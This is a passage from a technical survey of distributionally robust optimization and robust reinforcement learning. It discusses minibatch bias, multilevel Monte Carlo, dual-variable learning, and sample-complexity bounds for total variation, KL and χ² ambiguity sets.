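A supervised learner usually holds its whole training set, so it can compute the loss on every example, find the worst-case weights for the empirical distribution, and take a gradient step with those weights. The empirical worst case still differs from the true one, but bias accounts for little of the difference. For the χ² ball in the example, 100 stored samples give a bias of about 0.008 and a random error of about 0.43. Model-based methods in reinforcement learning also work from stored data, in the form of an empirical kernel. Yang and colleagues prove that the robust value computed from this kernel converges at the usual rate of 1/√n.

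The difficulty arises when each update uses only a few samples. In supervised learning, a full-batch step on N examples requires N loss evaluations, so training usually uses minibatches, which are small random subsets of the data. The worst case computed from a minibatch is biased, but it is always possible to enlarge the batch or return to the full dataset. A model-free agent moving through an environment sees only one next state each time it visits a state-action pair, discards that sample after the update, and cannot draw more from the same pair on demand.

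### Larger batches

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens if a supervised learner ignores the bias. The gradient of the worst-case loss on a random minibatch of size n is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that loss averaged over all such minibatches. Stochastic gradient descent therefore minimises this average, which lies below the true worst-case loss. For losses between 0 and B, the gap is at most of order B/√(βn) for CVaR at level β and B√((1 + ρ)(ln n)/n) for a χ² ball of radius ρ. If the learner penalises the χ² divergence instead of limiting it, the gap falls as 1/n.

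The bias in minibatch estimates of CVaR shrinks slowly as the minibatch grows. If a classifier errs on 10% of examples, the worst tenth are all errors, so its CVaR at β = 0.1 is 1 under 0-1 loss. A minibatch of ten estimates this from its single worst example, which is an error only 65% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.65. With minibatches of 100, the average rises to 0.88, so using ten times as many examples reduces the gap from the true value by a factor of about three.

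Yet when Levy and colleagues trained linear models on images, the error from minibatching was already negligible at a batch size of 10. This is consistent with their bounds, which cover the least favourable loss distributions. A surrogate that is too low by similar amounts for all good predictors also still has its minimum in nearly the right place. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full-batch training, and in theory the saving grows with the dataset. To come within ε of the minimum of a convex problem with N examples, the full-batch method takes on the order of N/ε² gradient evaluations, while their best method for CVaR takes on the order of 1/(βε²), regardless of N. For a χ² constraint they prove only a weaker bound, on the order of ρ/ε³.

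Robust Q-learning can use batches too, if a generative model supplies several next states for the same state and action. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) bounds the error after k updates with batches of n by three terms, of order 1/k, 1/n and 1/√(kn). The first and third also appear for ordinary Q-learning, and the second comes from the bias. If k and n are both about 1/ε, each term is about ε, and the total number of samples is about 1/ε². Ordinary Q-learning has the same dependence on ε, so correcting the bias does not worsen it. However, for KL balls the constants grow quickly as the smallest positive transition probability p shrinks.

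### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Batches leave some bias, however large they are. A randomised method removes it completely. Write w(n) for the average plug-in estimate from n samples. The true worst case is the limit of w(n), so it equals the first estimate plus all later corrections:

w(1) + [w(2) − w(1)] + [w(4) − w(2)] + [w(8) − w(4)] + …

Multilevel Monte Carlo draws a random level N, which takes the value k with probability p_k, and estimates only the correction at that level. It asks the simulator for 2^(N+1) next states and computes

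Δ = (estimate from all of them) − ½ (estimate from the first half) − ½ (estimate from the second half).

The method outputs the estimate from a single sample plus Δ/p_N. Each correction is included with probability p_k and divided by p_k, so the expected output is the sum of the whole series. For the χ² ball in the example, the series starts at 6.80, the first correction of −0.62 brings it to 6.18, and the rest bring it to 5.59. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2025) applies the same idea to the backup of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which is also a nonlinear function of a mean.

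The probabilities p_k affect both the number of samples needed and the variance of the estimate. With p_k = 0.6 × 0.4ᵏ, the method uses six next states per estimate on average. With p_k = 0.4 × 0.6ᵏ, the average is infinite, because the batch size doubles at each level while the probability falls by less than half. The first robust Q-learning method of this kind, published by Liu and co-authors in 2022, had this defect. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) reports the defect and chooses probabilities that keep the expected number constant. If p_k falls too quickly, however, dividing by it makes the variance infinite. In smooth problems, Δ² falls by a factor of about four per level, so p_k has to fall by a factor of between two and four.

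Even if the average batch size is six, an occasional batch can contain a thousand samples. Liang and colleagues object that the method needs unbounded memory or computing time, and that it cannot be used on a single trajectory, where it is impossible to draw more samples of the same transition on request. Some authors therefore truncate the series. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) does this for KL and χ² balls, setting the highest level according to the desired accuracy. Levy and colleagues truncate it at batch size n, which gives an unbiased gradient of their surrogate from about ln n examples instead of n. This gives their best bounds for CVaR and the χ² penalty, but in their experiments the extra variance made the method perform worse than plain minibatches with a well-chosen batch size.

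### Learning the dual variable along with everything else

The bias comes from choosing new dual variables for every batch. The total variation ball makes this visible. With the lowest value equal to 0 and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case value is

max over τ of 0.9τ − E max(τ − V, 0),

and the best threshold τ is 10. If the learner keeps τ at 10, a single next state gives an estimate of 9, 5 or −1, depending on whether the state is worth 10, 6 or 0. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 these average exactly 5.8. If the learner instead picks the best τ for each sample, it gets 9, 5.4 or 0, and the average is the biased 6.12.

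So a learner can keep the dual variable τ from one sample to the next and improve it gradually. Robustness still holds while τ is wrong, because any fixed τ gives a lower bound on the worst-case value (τ = 6 gives 4.2, for example).

In supervised learning this is easiest for CVaR, whose dual is an ordinary expected loss that depends on the predictor's parameters and τ. At β = 0.1, gradient descent raises τ by nine small steps when an example's loss exceeds it and lowers τ by one step otherwise. These balance when a tenth of the examples have losses above τ. Only those examples change the predictor, and they have ten times their usual weight, which adds noise and weakens the guarantee. Levy and colleagues give a bound of order 1/(β²ε²) for this method, which is 1/β times the bound for their own method.

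The dual for a χ² ball of fixed radius divides by λ, so it becomes unstable when λ is small. Levy and colleagues cite Namkoong and Duchi, who reported in 2016 that joint gradient descent on this dual failed to converge in practice. Namkoong and Duchi instead alternated between updating the predictor and updating the adversary's weights on the training examples. Their method needs on the order of (1 + ρN)/ε² gradient evaluations. If the ambiguity set only has to cover sampling error, ρ is about 1/N and the number of evaluations is of the same order as for ERM. If the set has to cover a real change in the distribution, ρ does not shrink with N, and for ρ of order 1 or more the method loses its advantage over full-batch training.

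With one weight per group of examples, the adversary has far fewer numbers to learn. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural networks. At each step, the method draws a minibatch from the whole dataset, updates the parameters with the standard optimiser Adam, and raises the weights of groups with high loss. For fixed weights, the objective is a weighted sum of losses, so the minibatch gradient is unbiased. Solving for the exact worst-case weights at each step would replace each group's loss with its exponential, and a minibatch containing only part of a group would then give a biased gradient. Feoktistov and colleagues also argue that exact worst-case weights can do harm early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network has not yet learned much. They prove convergence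 without assuming convexity.

Robust Q-learning needs dual variables for each state-action pair, and under sa-rectangularity those of different pairs do not interact. Jiao and Li describe a 2023 method by Yang and co-authors that follows one trajectory and, after each transition, updates the Q-table and takes a gradient ascent step on a dual variable. The method penalises the divergence instead of limiting it. The dual variable has to settle faster than the Q-values that depend on it, which slows the whole procedure. The proven error for the χ² version falls as t^(−1/3) after t steps, compared with t^(−1/2) for ordinary Q-learning, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps instead of four.

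Liang and colleagues keep a hard radius, for a family of divergences that includes KL and χ². Fixing the dual variable isn't enough for them, because their dual contains a root of an expectation. For χ² it reads

max over η of η − √( (1 + ρ) E max(η − V, 0)² ).

The algorithm therefore tracks two running averages for each state-action pair, one of max(η − V, 0) and one of its square, which together give the slope in η. The averages change fastest, η more slowly and the Q-table slowest, so each has nearly settled before the next changes much. In the example, η converges to 18.87 and the averages to 12.07 and 160.2. The formula then gives the correct value of 5.59, even though the learner sees only one next state at a time. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but gives no rate.

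When there are too many states for a table, a function can play the part of the dual variables. This is the idea behind the robust fitted Q-iteration of Panaganti and co-authors (2022), which learns from a fixed dataset. For total variation, the learner looks for a function g(s, a) that maximises the average over the data of

(1 − ρ) g(s, a) − max( g(s, a) − V(s′), 0 ).

Maximising over all functions g chooses the best threshold τ at each state-action pair, so a single regression over the dataset replaces a separate optimisation for each pair. A second regression then fits Q to targets that use g. Each recorded transition contributes an unbiased term, even if its state never occurs again in the data. If the function class is too narrow to contain the best thresholds, the targets are too low, as they are with any suboptimal τ.

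### Gradients under the current worst case

A learner can also work directly with the worst distribution. Let P\* be the worst distribution for a predictor with parameters θ. If it is the only one, then

∇ (worst-case loss) = E_P\* ∇ℓ.

P\* changes with θ, but because P\* already maximises the expected loss, a small change in it has no first-order effect on that loss. The learner can therefore find P\*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step, without differentiating through the adversary's problem. It still has to compute expectations under P\*, which it cannot sample from.

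Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, do this for Wasserstein balls. They replace the search for the most damaging perturbation of each training example by a soft maximum over random perturbations. The method draws several perturbed copies z′ of an example z, gives each a weight proportional to

exp( (ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′))/ε ),

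and averages the gradients with these weights. If ε = 1 and the exponents of two copies are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The smoothed objective contains the logarithm of an average over all perturbations, so by Jensen's inequality a finite number of copies again gives too low a worst case on average, and more copies reduce the error. They can be expensive. In one of their network problems, with 350 links, 100 training examples and 10 copies of each, a full gradient step would involve about 122 million random numbers, and Villuendas and colleagues use minibatches instead.

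Policy gradient methods improve a parametrised policy by following the gradient of its return. In a robust MDP, the worst-case kernel depends on the policy through the policy's values. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) shows for finite-horizon problems that if the worst-case kernel is unique, the robust gradient is the ordinary policy gradient computed with that kernel held fixed. The paper credits earlier work with related results. Wang and Zou derived robust policy gradients for contamination sets in 2022, and a 2023 method alternates between approximating the worst-case kernel and taking an ordinary gradient step under it.

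The worst kernel can fail to be unique at the best policy. Recall the problem in which "left" fails with probability p, "right" fails with probability 1 − p, and the two actions share p. If the agent goes left with probability q, its worst-case failure probability is the larger of q and 1 − q. This function has a kink at the best policy, q = ½, where every p is equally bad and the gradient under a fixed kernel can be anything from −1 to 1. Hafsi and colleagues treat sa-rectangular sets, where kinks come from ties between worst kernels at single state-action pairs. At a kink they use one-sided derivatives, which take the least favourable of the worst kernels for each direction in which the policy might move. With finitely many states and actions, a linear program computes these derivatives, and an ascent method based on them never makes the policy worse.

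When a Wasserstein ball has a unique worst case, the dual also gives a way to simulate it, by drawing a next state from the nominal kernel and moving it to the place where the next-state value plus the transport penalty is lowest.

### Redirecting the sampled next state

Jiao and Li, in the October 2026 version of their paper, do something similar for total variation balls, on a single trajectory and without estimating the kernel. The adversary moves a probability of ρ from the highest-valued next states to the lowest-valued state of the whole MDP, s_min. A learner can imitate this one sample at a time. Let τ be the threshold at which the top fraction ρ of next-state values begins. After observing a next state x, the learner

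- keeps x if V(x) is below τ,
- replaces x by s_min if V(x) is above τ,
- replaces x by s_min with a certain probability if V(x) equals τ, chosen so that the total probability moved is exactly ρ.

In the three-outcome example with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 10. States worth 10 occur half the time, so the learner redirects one in five of them. This gives the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is the worst in the ball and has an average value of 5.8. The learner then applies the usual Q-learning update with the replacement state.

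The learner has to estimate τ, and a small error would be serious. With a threshold of 9.99, it would redirect every state worth 10 and the average would drop to 1.8, while with 10.01 it would redirect none of them and the average would be 6.8. Jiao and Li therefore estimate a short interval around τ and the probabilities that the next-state value exceeds its lower end (a) and its upper end (b). The learner always redirects values above the interval, never redirects values below it, and redirects values inside it with probability (ρ − b)/(a − b). For an interval from 9.9 to 10.1, that probability is (0.1 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.2, which is the correct value.

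The learner finds the interval by bisection, starting with one that covers every possible value. Over a set number of visits to the pair, it counts how often the next-state value exceeds the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if the share is above ρ and the lower half if it is below. When γ = 0.9, ten rounds shrink the interval's width to less than 0.01. The learner needs only a counter and a few numbers per pair, without storing any next states.

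The right threshold depends on V, which changes during learning, so the algorithm runs in stages and holds V fixed within each. In stage k, the learner updates the Q-table using the value function from the end of stage k − 2 and the thresholds it estimated for that function in stage k − 1. It also uses the stage k transitions to estimate thresholds for the value function from the end of stage k − 1, for use in stage k + 1. The learner therefore never applies a threshold to the data it used to estimate that threshold. The schedule looks designed more for the proof than for practice. The first stage takes over a third of the data but teaches the Q-table only the immediate rewards, because the value function it uses is zero.

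Memory stays of order SA, as for ordinary Q-learning, because the algorithm stores only a handful of numbers for each state-action pair.

Jiao and Li prove that, with high probability, every entry of the Q-table is within ε of the optimal robust value after a number of steps of order

1/( μ ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, ρ) ) + t/( μ(1 − γ) ),

up to logarithmic factors. Here μ is the long-run share of time that the trajectory spends at the least visited state-action pair, and t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. The theorem assumes an sa-rectangular total variation ball, finitely many states and actions, known deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, and γ of at least ½. It also assumes that a fixed policy collects the data and that its state-action pairs approach their long-run frequencies at a uniform rate from any start. The step sizes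 and the number of visits in each round of bisection depend on μ, which a learner would have to know or guess.

The bound is no larger than the one they quote for ordinary Q-learning, and smaller when ρ exceeds 1 − γ. It is a factor of 1/(1 − γ) above the best that any method could achieve, and Jiao and Li conjecture that plain Q-learning cannot avoid this factor. They compare it with the bounds of other model-free methods, where p is again the smallest positive transition probability:

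| Method | Ambiguity set | Data | Samples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | KL | generative model | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵ρ⁴p⁶) |
| Batches with variance reduction | KL | generative model | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴p³) |
| Dual updates (Yang and co-authors, 2023) | χ² | one trajectory | (1/(1 − γ)⁶ + t³)/(μ⁹ε³(1 − γ)⁹) |
| Redirected states | total variation | generative model | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, ρ)) |
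| Redirected states | total variation | one trajectory | the bound above |

Both KL results also require a radius no larger than about p. On a single trajectory, the KL bound for redirection can be far smaller than the χ² bound for the dual updates. Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs, and the trajectory visits them equally often and mixes within ten steps. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the formulas then give about 10¹⁰ steps for redirection and 10⁵⁴ for the dual updates. Both are upper bounds, and the second is probably very loose. They also concern different ambiguity sets, so they do not measure the difficulty of the same problem. Jiao and Li acknowledge this and explain that Yang and co-authors gave an explicit rate only for χ². The dual method also covers a much wider range of divergences.

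Redirection depends on the total variation adversary sending all the probability it moves to one state, which the learner can identify from its own table. A KL adversary spreads the probability it moves over several states. In the example with radius 0.05, it multiplies the three probabilities by 0.74, 1.02 and 1.62. To imitate this, the learner would have to redirect some of the states worth 10 to each of the other two, in proportions that depend on nominal probabilities it hasn't estimated. Jiao and Li leave other ambiguity sets to future work.

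## How much data a robust solution needs, and what no amount of training data can show

Even an unbiased worst-case estimate has random error, and reducing that error can take far more data than it would for an ordinary mean.

### Rare errors in supervised learning

An estimate of the worst-case loss over small subpopulations uses only a fraction of the sample. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.5% of examples. Its CVaR at β = 0.01, the average loss over the worst hundredth of the data, is 0.5, because half of the examples in that hundredth are errors. With 10,000 examples, the measured error rate has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The CVaR is 100 times the error rate, so its standard error is 7 percentage points.

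Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 500,000 examples, whereas 2,500 are enough to measure an ordinary error rate of 50% with the same precision. Labelling the subpopulation would only halve the first number, because collecting 2,500 members of a known group that makes up 1% of the data takes 250,000 examples.

CVaR multiplies each probability by at most 1/β. A χ² or KL ball has no such cap, so very rare errors can greatly increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a predictor has loss 1 with a small probability q and loss 0 otherwise. A χ² adversary with radius ρ can raise q to about √(ρq). If q = 1/n, a sample of n examples has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. The learner then cannot distinguish this predictor from a perfect one, although its worst-case loss is about √(ρ/n). Therefore, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than 1/√n, which is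 also the usual rate for estimating a mean.

The same argument gives slower rates for other divergences. Consider the family

φ(w) = (wᵏ − kw + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), with k > 1,

which gives half the χ² divergence at k = 2 and approaches KL as k falls to 1. The adversary can now raise q to an amount proportional to q^((k−1)/k), so the undetectable loss is of order n^(−(k−1)/k). In 2021 Duchi and Namkoong, whose work Yang and colleagues describe as the most closely related to their own, proved that the best possible rate in supervised learning is the slower of this and 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as much data at k = 2, eight times as much at k = 1.5 and 32 times as much at k = 1.25.

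For KL, the undetectable loss shrinks more slowly than any power of n. At radius 0.5, the adversary can raise an error probability of one in 10,000 to 8.6%, and one in a million to 5.1%. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the undetectable loss only from 8.6 points to 5.1. These rates are for the least favourable distribution. If no possible outcome has a probability below some p, a sample much larger than 1/p will contain all of them, and the difficulty disappears. This is why many bounds for KL sets in reinforcement learning depend on p.

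### Total variation and χ² sets with a generative model

With a generative model, an ordinary MDP requires on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, as noted earlier. Early bounds for robust MDPs were much larger. According to Yang and colleagues, a bound by Zhou and co-authors that grew exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) had given readers the false impression that robust problems are exponentially harder. Their own bound for a total variation ball is polynomial, of order

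S²A(1 + ρ)²/(ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

It still cannot be tight, because it grows without limit as ρ goes to zero, where the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

Shi and co-authors later found the right order, up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues, in their work on KL sets, quote it as

SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min( 1/ρ, 1/(1 − γ) ).

For γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.2, the factor multiplying SA/ε² is 50,000 for the robust MDP and 1,000,000 for an ordinary MDP. In the earlier polynomial bound, the factor is 3.6 billion, multiplied by an additional S.

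A robust problem can need less data because its value function has a smaller range. Let M be the highest robust value of any state and m the lowest. The adversary can always move a probability of ρ to the worst state, so with rewards between 0 and 1,

M ≤ 1 + γ( (1 − ρ)M + ρm ).

The worst state has a reward of at least 0 and no next state is worth less than m, so m ≥ γm. Subtracting gives

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)),

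which is 4.8 in the example, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. When next-state values differ less, each backup has a smaller random error. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove the corresponding result for problems with H steps and no discounting, where the range is at most (1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ)/ρ. This never exceeds the smaller of H and 1/ρ.

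The saving depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest range in the ordinary problem but 20% of the range in the robust one. If each solution must be accurate to 1% of the corresponding range, the ordinary MDP needs about a million samples per state-action pair and the robust one about 22 million.

For χ² balls, Shi and co-authors have a lower bound of order

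SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) × ( 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) ),

and an upper bound in which max(ρ, √ρ) replaces ρ in the bracket. At γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.16, the leading factors are 17 million and 41 million. Every distribution in this χ² ball also lies in the total variation ball of radius 0.2, so the smaller set requires far more data. A χ² adversary cannot send the agent to the worst state from everywhere, so the range of values need not shrink, and it can multiply the probability of a rare transition many times over.

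Yang and colleagues' upper bounds on the sample size are larger by a factor of A or A² when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, a weaker condition than (s,a)-rectangularity. The extra factor arises because their proof has to cover randomised policies as well as deterministic ones. Wang and colleagues list a later bound for s-rectangular KL sets without this factor, so at least for KL it came from the method of proof.

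### KL sets and the smallest transition probability

Until recently, the best upper bound for KL sets was of order SA/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where p is the smallest positive transition probability of the nominal kernel. It applied even to tiny radii, where the problem is almost an ordinary MDP. For radii up to 1, Wang and colleagues improve it to

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) × [ min( e^(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p ) + √ρ/(1 − γ) ],

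up to constants and logarithms. For radii between 1 and ln(1/p), the bracket becomes 1/p + e^ρ/(1 − γ). The method is robust value iteration on the empirical kernel, so the improvement lies in the analysis.

They also prove a lower bound for radii from 1 − γ up to ln(1/p), in which the bracket is

max( 1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p ).

The last term shows that no algorithm can completely eliminate the dependence on p. For smaller radii, the ordinary lower bound applies, and the bracket is 1.

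The table gives the leading factors for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, without constants and logarithms. Each factor multiplies SA/ε², except the one in the last row, which multiplies SA alone.

| KL radius | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 3.2 billion | 10 million |
| 1 | 10 billion | 270 million |
| 6 | 40 billion | 40 billion |
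| 9.3 or more | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the first row, robustness requires no extra data, but a KL radius of 0.0001 allows only very small changes, such as a breakdown probability of 10.4% instead of 10%. The bounds are furthest apart at a radius of 0.01, where they differ by a factor of 1,000. Wang and colleagues' detailed comparison of the bounds contradicts their introduction, which states that the gap is never more than the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p, or 100 here. If p is at least 1 − γ, so that no transition is very rare, the largest gap is 1/√(1 − γ), or 10 in the example.

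The sudden fall in the last row occurs because the problem becomes the worst-path problem described earlier once the radius reaches ln(1/p), which is 9.21 here. The learner then only needs to know which next states are possible. It can find them all with about 1/p samples from each state-action pair, times a logarithmic factor, and this number no longer depends on ε. At a slightly smaller radius, the worst case still depends on the exact probabilities. Because the threshold depends on p, a learner has to know a lower bound on p before it can safely ignore how often each next state occurs.

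### Learning only from the training environment

All these sample sizes assume that the learner can query any state. Lu and colleagues show with a two-state example that robust learning can be impossible for an agent that learns online, because it cannot query states at will.

The process lasts three steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In training, the agent starts in the good state and stays there whatever it does. In the bad state, one action is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, for example with probability 0.9 rather than 0.5. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius 0.2 around each transition distribution.

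At the last step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. One step earlier, the adversary lowers the chance of recovery by 0.2, so the bad state is worth 0.7 with the right action and 0.3 with the wrong one. The good state is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. At the start, the adversary sends the agent to the bad state with probability 0.2, and the robust value is

1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58

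if the agent would take the right action there, and 2.50 if it would take the wrong one.

The agent never sees the bad state in training. If the two actions swapped roles, the training data would be the same, so no algorithm can do better than guess. In at least one of the two versions, the expected loss of robust value is 0.04 or more per episode. The regret, which is this loss summed over K training episodes, is therefore at least 0.04K, and the average loss never falls below 0.04. The agent still earns the maximum reward of 3 in every training episode. Lu and colleagues build longer problems from the same idea and obtain a regret of order ρHK for H steps per episode.

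With a generative model, this problem is easy, because a hundred queries of each action in the bad state would almost certainly show which is better. Reaching the bad state only very rarely in training doesn't help much either. If the good state leads to it with probability 2⁻ᴴ, the nominal kernel can reach every state, but for H = 30 the agent would see the bad state about once in a billion attempts. Dong and co-authors had earlier claimed that full support was enough for efficient online learning with total variation sets. Lu and colleagues report essential errors in the proof, as does *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

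Learning with several agents has the same problem. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) constructs a game in which support shift makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K. In another of its examples, without support shift, regret still grows at least as the square root of K times the number of joint actions. Three agents with ten actions each already have 1,000 joint actions.

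### Making the worst state worthless

Lu and colleagues recover efficient learning by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero, which they call the vanishing minimal value assumption. A total variation adversary shifts probability to the worst state. If that state has zero value under every policy, the agent does not need to know how to act there.

The assumption also changes the form of the worst case. For a value function with minimum zero,

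min over the total variation ball of E V = (1 − ρ) × min over B of E V,

where B contains the distributions that give each next state at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal probability. This is the CVaR form of the total variation worst case, without the term for the most extreme outcome. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, the worst nine tenths of outcomes have an average value of 6.44, and 0.9 × 6.44 gives the familiar 5.8. The set B gives no probability to states that the nominal kernel never reaches, so training data can be enough to compute the worst case over it.

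The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the robust value of every state-action pair, and acts on the upper one. Pairs with little data have high upper estimates, so the agent tends to try them. Under the assumption, it finds a policy within ε of optimal after a number of episodes of order

min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε²,

for sufficiently small ε. For H = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the leading factor is 50,000, as with a generative model at an effective horizon of 100. But this formula counts episodes, each of which contains 100 transitions. At ρ = 0, it agrees with the best possible order for ordinary online learning.

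The assumption holds if the process has a fail state that gives zero reward and that the agent can never leave under the nominal kernel. A machine broken beyond repair is in such a state. In an inventory problem that Lu and colleagues study, the fail state is an absorbing emergency state. Their condition is slightly more general, since it also covers states that have zero value only because the adversary can prevent every escape from them.

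A modeller could add an artificial fail state to any problem, but for ρ > 0 this changes the problem. In the two-state example, the adversary would send the agent to the new state instead of the bad one, and the robust value would be 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 whatever the agent does in the bad state. The regret would disappear because the objective would no longer reward the agent for learning how to recover. If deployment led to the original bad state, the agent would still not have learned which action to take. So the fail-state assumption suits failures from which there is no recovery, but it doesn't help an agent prepare for recoverable situations it never met in training.

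### Which sets leave the training support

Whether support shift can arise depends on the ambiguity set. KL and χ² balls only reweight outcomes that training can produce, while total variation and Wasserstein balls can include new ones. However, Lu and colleagues note that earlier work on total variation sets in robust reinforcement learning defined the distance as a φ-divergence, which implicitly excludes new outcomes. The ball around a deterministic transition then contains only the nominal distribution. In the two-state example, the set would no longer contain the change that causes the difficulty, so the robust value would be the full 3 and there would be no regret.

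Supervised learning involves the same choice. If the river camera never took a picture in fog, no KL ball around its training distribution contains foggy pictures, however large the radius, so a predictor that minimises the worst case over such a ball has no guarantee in fog. An unrestricted total variation ball contains foggy pictures, with any labels the adversary chooses. But it adds the same amount to every classifier's error rate, as it did for classifiers A and B, so it is no use for choosing a classifier for fog.

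A Wasserstein ball that moves inputs but keeps their labels is more informative. It treats a slightly foggy picture of a sea bass as a picture of a sea bass, so it penalises a classifier that changes its answer. The assumption that slight fog leaves the label unchanged comes from whoever chose the distance and fixed the labels, not from the training data. More clear-weather pictures would make the estimate of the worst case more precise but would not test this assumption.

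In supervised learning, the counterpart of a generative model would be someone who labels any picture on request. The modeller could then sample foggy pictures like any other input. Without such a labeller, the modeller can use an uncertainty set that excludes new outcomes, or include them and rely on assumptions about their labels or values.

### Rare visits within the same support

Efficient online learning requires more than keeping to the training support. He et al. measure the remaining difficulty with a visitation ratio, which is the probability of being in a given state at a given step under the worst-case kernel, divided by the probability under the nominal kernel, for a given policy. C is the largest such ratio. It is 1 in an ordinary MDP and infinite in the two-state example.

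A KL set can make C large, but never infinite. At radius 0.5, the probability that the agent reaches a particular state in an episode can rise from 0.01% to 8.6%, a factor of 860. At the original rate, the agent would need about a million training episodes to see that state a hundred times.

He et al. give an algorithm for total variation, KL and χ² sets whose regret after K episodes grows as √(CK), times factors that depend on the size of the problem and, for KL, on the smallest transition probability. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to C. In their hardest examples, C is 2^(2A), where A is the number of actions. With 20 actions, C is about a trillion, and the average loss per episode cannot become small until the number of episodes is of that order.

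A fail state does not solve this problem for KL uncertainty sets. With a total variation set and a fail state, He and colleagues show that the worst-case kernel never gives any other state a higher transition probability than the nominal kernel does. States that are rare in training therefore stay rare in the worst case. A KL adversary can shift probability to several states at once. Over several steps and with a large enough radius, it can make a rare state common, and the agent's decisions in that state still affect the return.

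### What offline data must contain

An offline learner cannot collect missing data, so every guarantee must assume something about what the dataset covers. The offline bounds of Yang and colleagues replace the factor SA with 1/ν, where ν is the smallest positive frequency of any state-action pair in the dataset, and keep the other factors of S. If 10,000 pairs occur equally often, 1/ν is 10,000, the same factor as with a generative model. If one pair makes up a millionth of the data, the bound is a hundred times larger, even if a good policy would never use that pair.

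He et al. list several later conditions that focus on the data that matter for the robust policy, including the robust partial coverage of Blanchet et al. Partial coverage requires data on the states and actions that the optimal robust policy would visit under the nominal kernel and the other kernels in the ambiguity set. Full coverage requires this for other policies as well. The required sample size grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which compares how often a policy would visit a state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data. If the worst-case kernel sends the agent to a state 20% of the time and only 1% of the data come from that state, the ratio is 20.

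Lu and colleagues quote a bound of order C\*H⁴S²A/ε² for partial coverage with a total variation set, where C\* is the coefficient. The bound they quote for robust fitted Q-iteration, which learns a function instead of separate dual variables, requires full coverage and a fail state.

An ordinary log may satisfy these conditions for the nominal kernel but not for the ambiguity set. If an operator always ran a machine slowly and it never broke, the log covers slow running in the training environment but contains no repairs. If slow running can also cause breakdowns under some kernels in the ambiguity set, learning a robust policy requires data on repairs. In the two-state example, a log can contain data on the bad state only if some episodes started there, whatever policy produced it. A theorem that assumes good coverage therefore applies only if someone has already collected data from the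 states that become important after the shift.

### Penalised objectives and average reward

Replacing the hard limit on the adversary with a charge of λ per unit of total variation, He and colleagues obtain a backup that simplifies to the expected value of

min( V(s′), min V + λ )

under the nominal kernel. The adversary moves probability away from any state that is more than λ above the worst one. In the three-outcome example with λ = 8, this reduces the value 10 to 8 and gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8. For a fixed V, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate, as with contamination sets.

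Penalties simplify the computation. For KL, they also remove the smallest transition probability from the regret bound, but they add the factor λe^(H/λ). For H = 100 and λ = 10, the exponential is about 22,000, and the required sample size scales with its square. He et al. prove a lower bound of order √(CK) for penalties, the same as for hard limits, so a penalty does not make exploration easier in general.

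Another extension drops discounting and judges a policy by its average reward per step over an infinite run. The range of the value function then has a counterpart in the span of the bias function, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make in the long run. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a generative model,

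SA × span²/(p²ε²)

samples are enough for a near-optimal policy, up to logarithms. Their algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair, and does not need to know p or the span.

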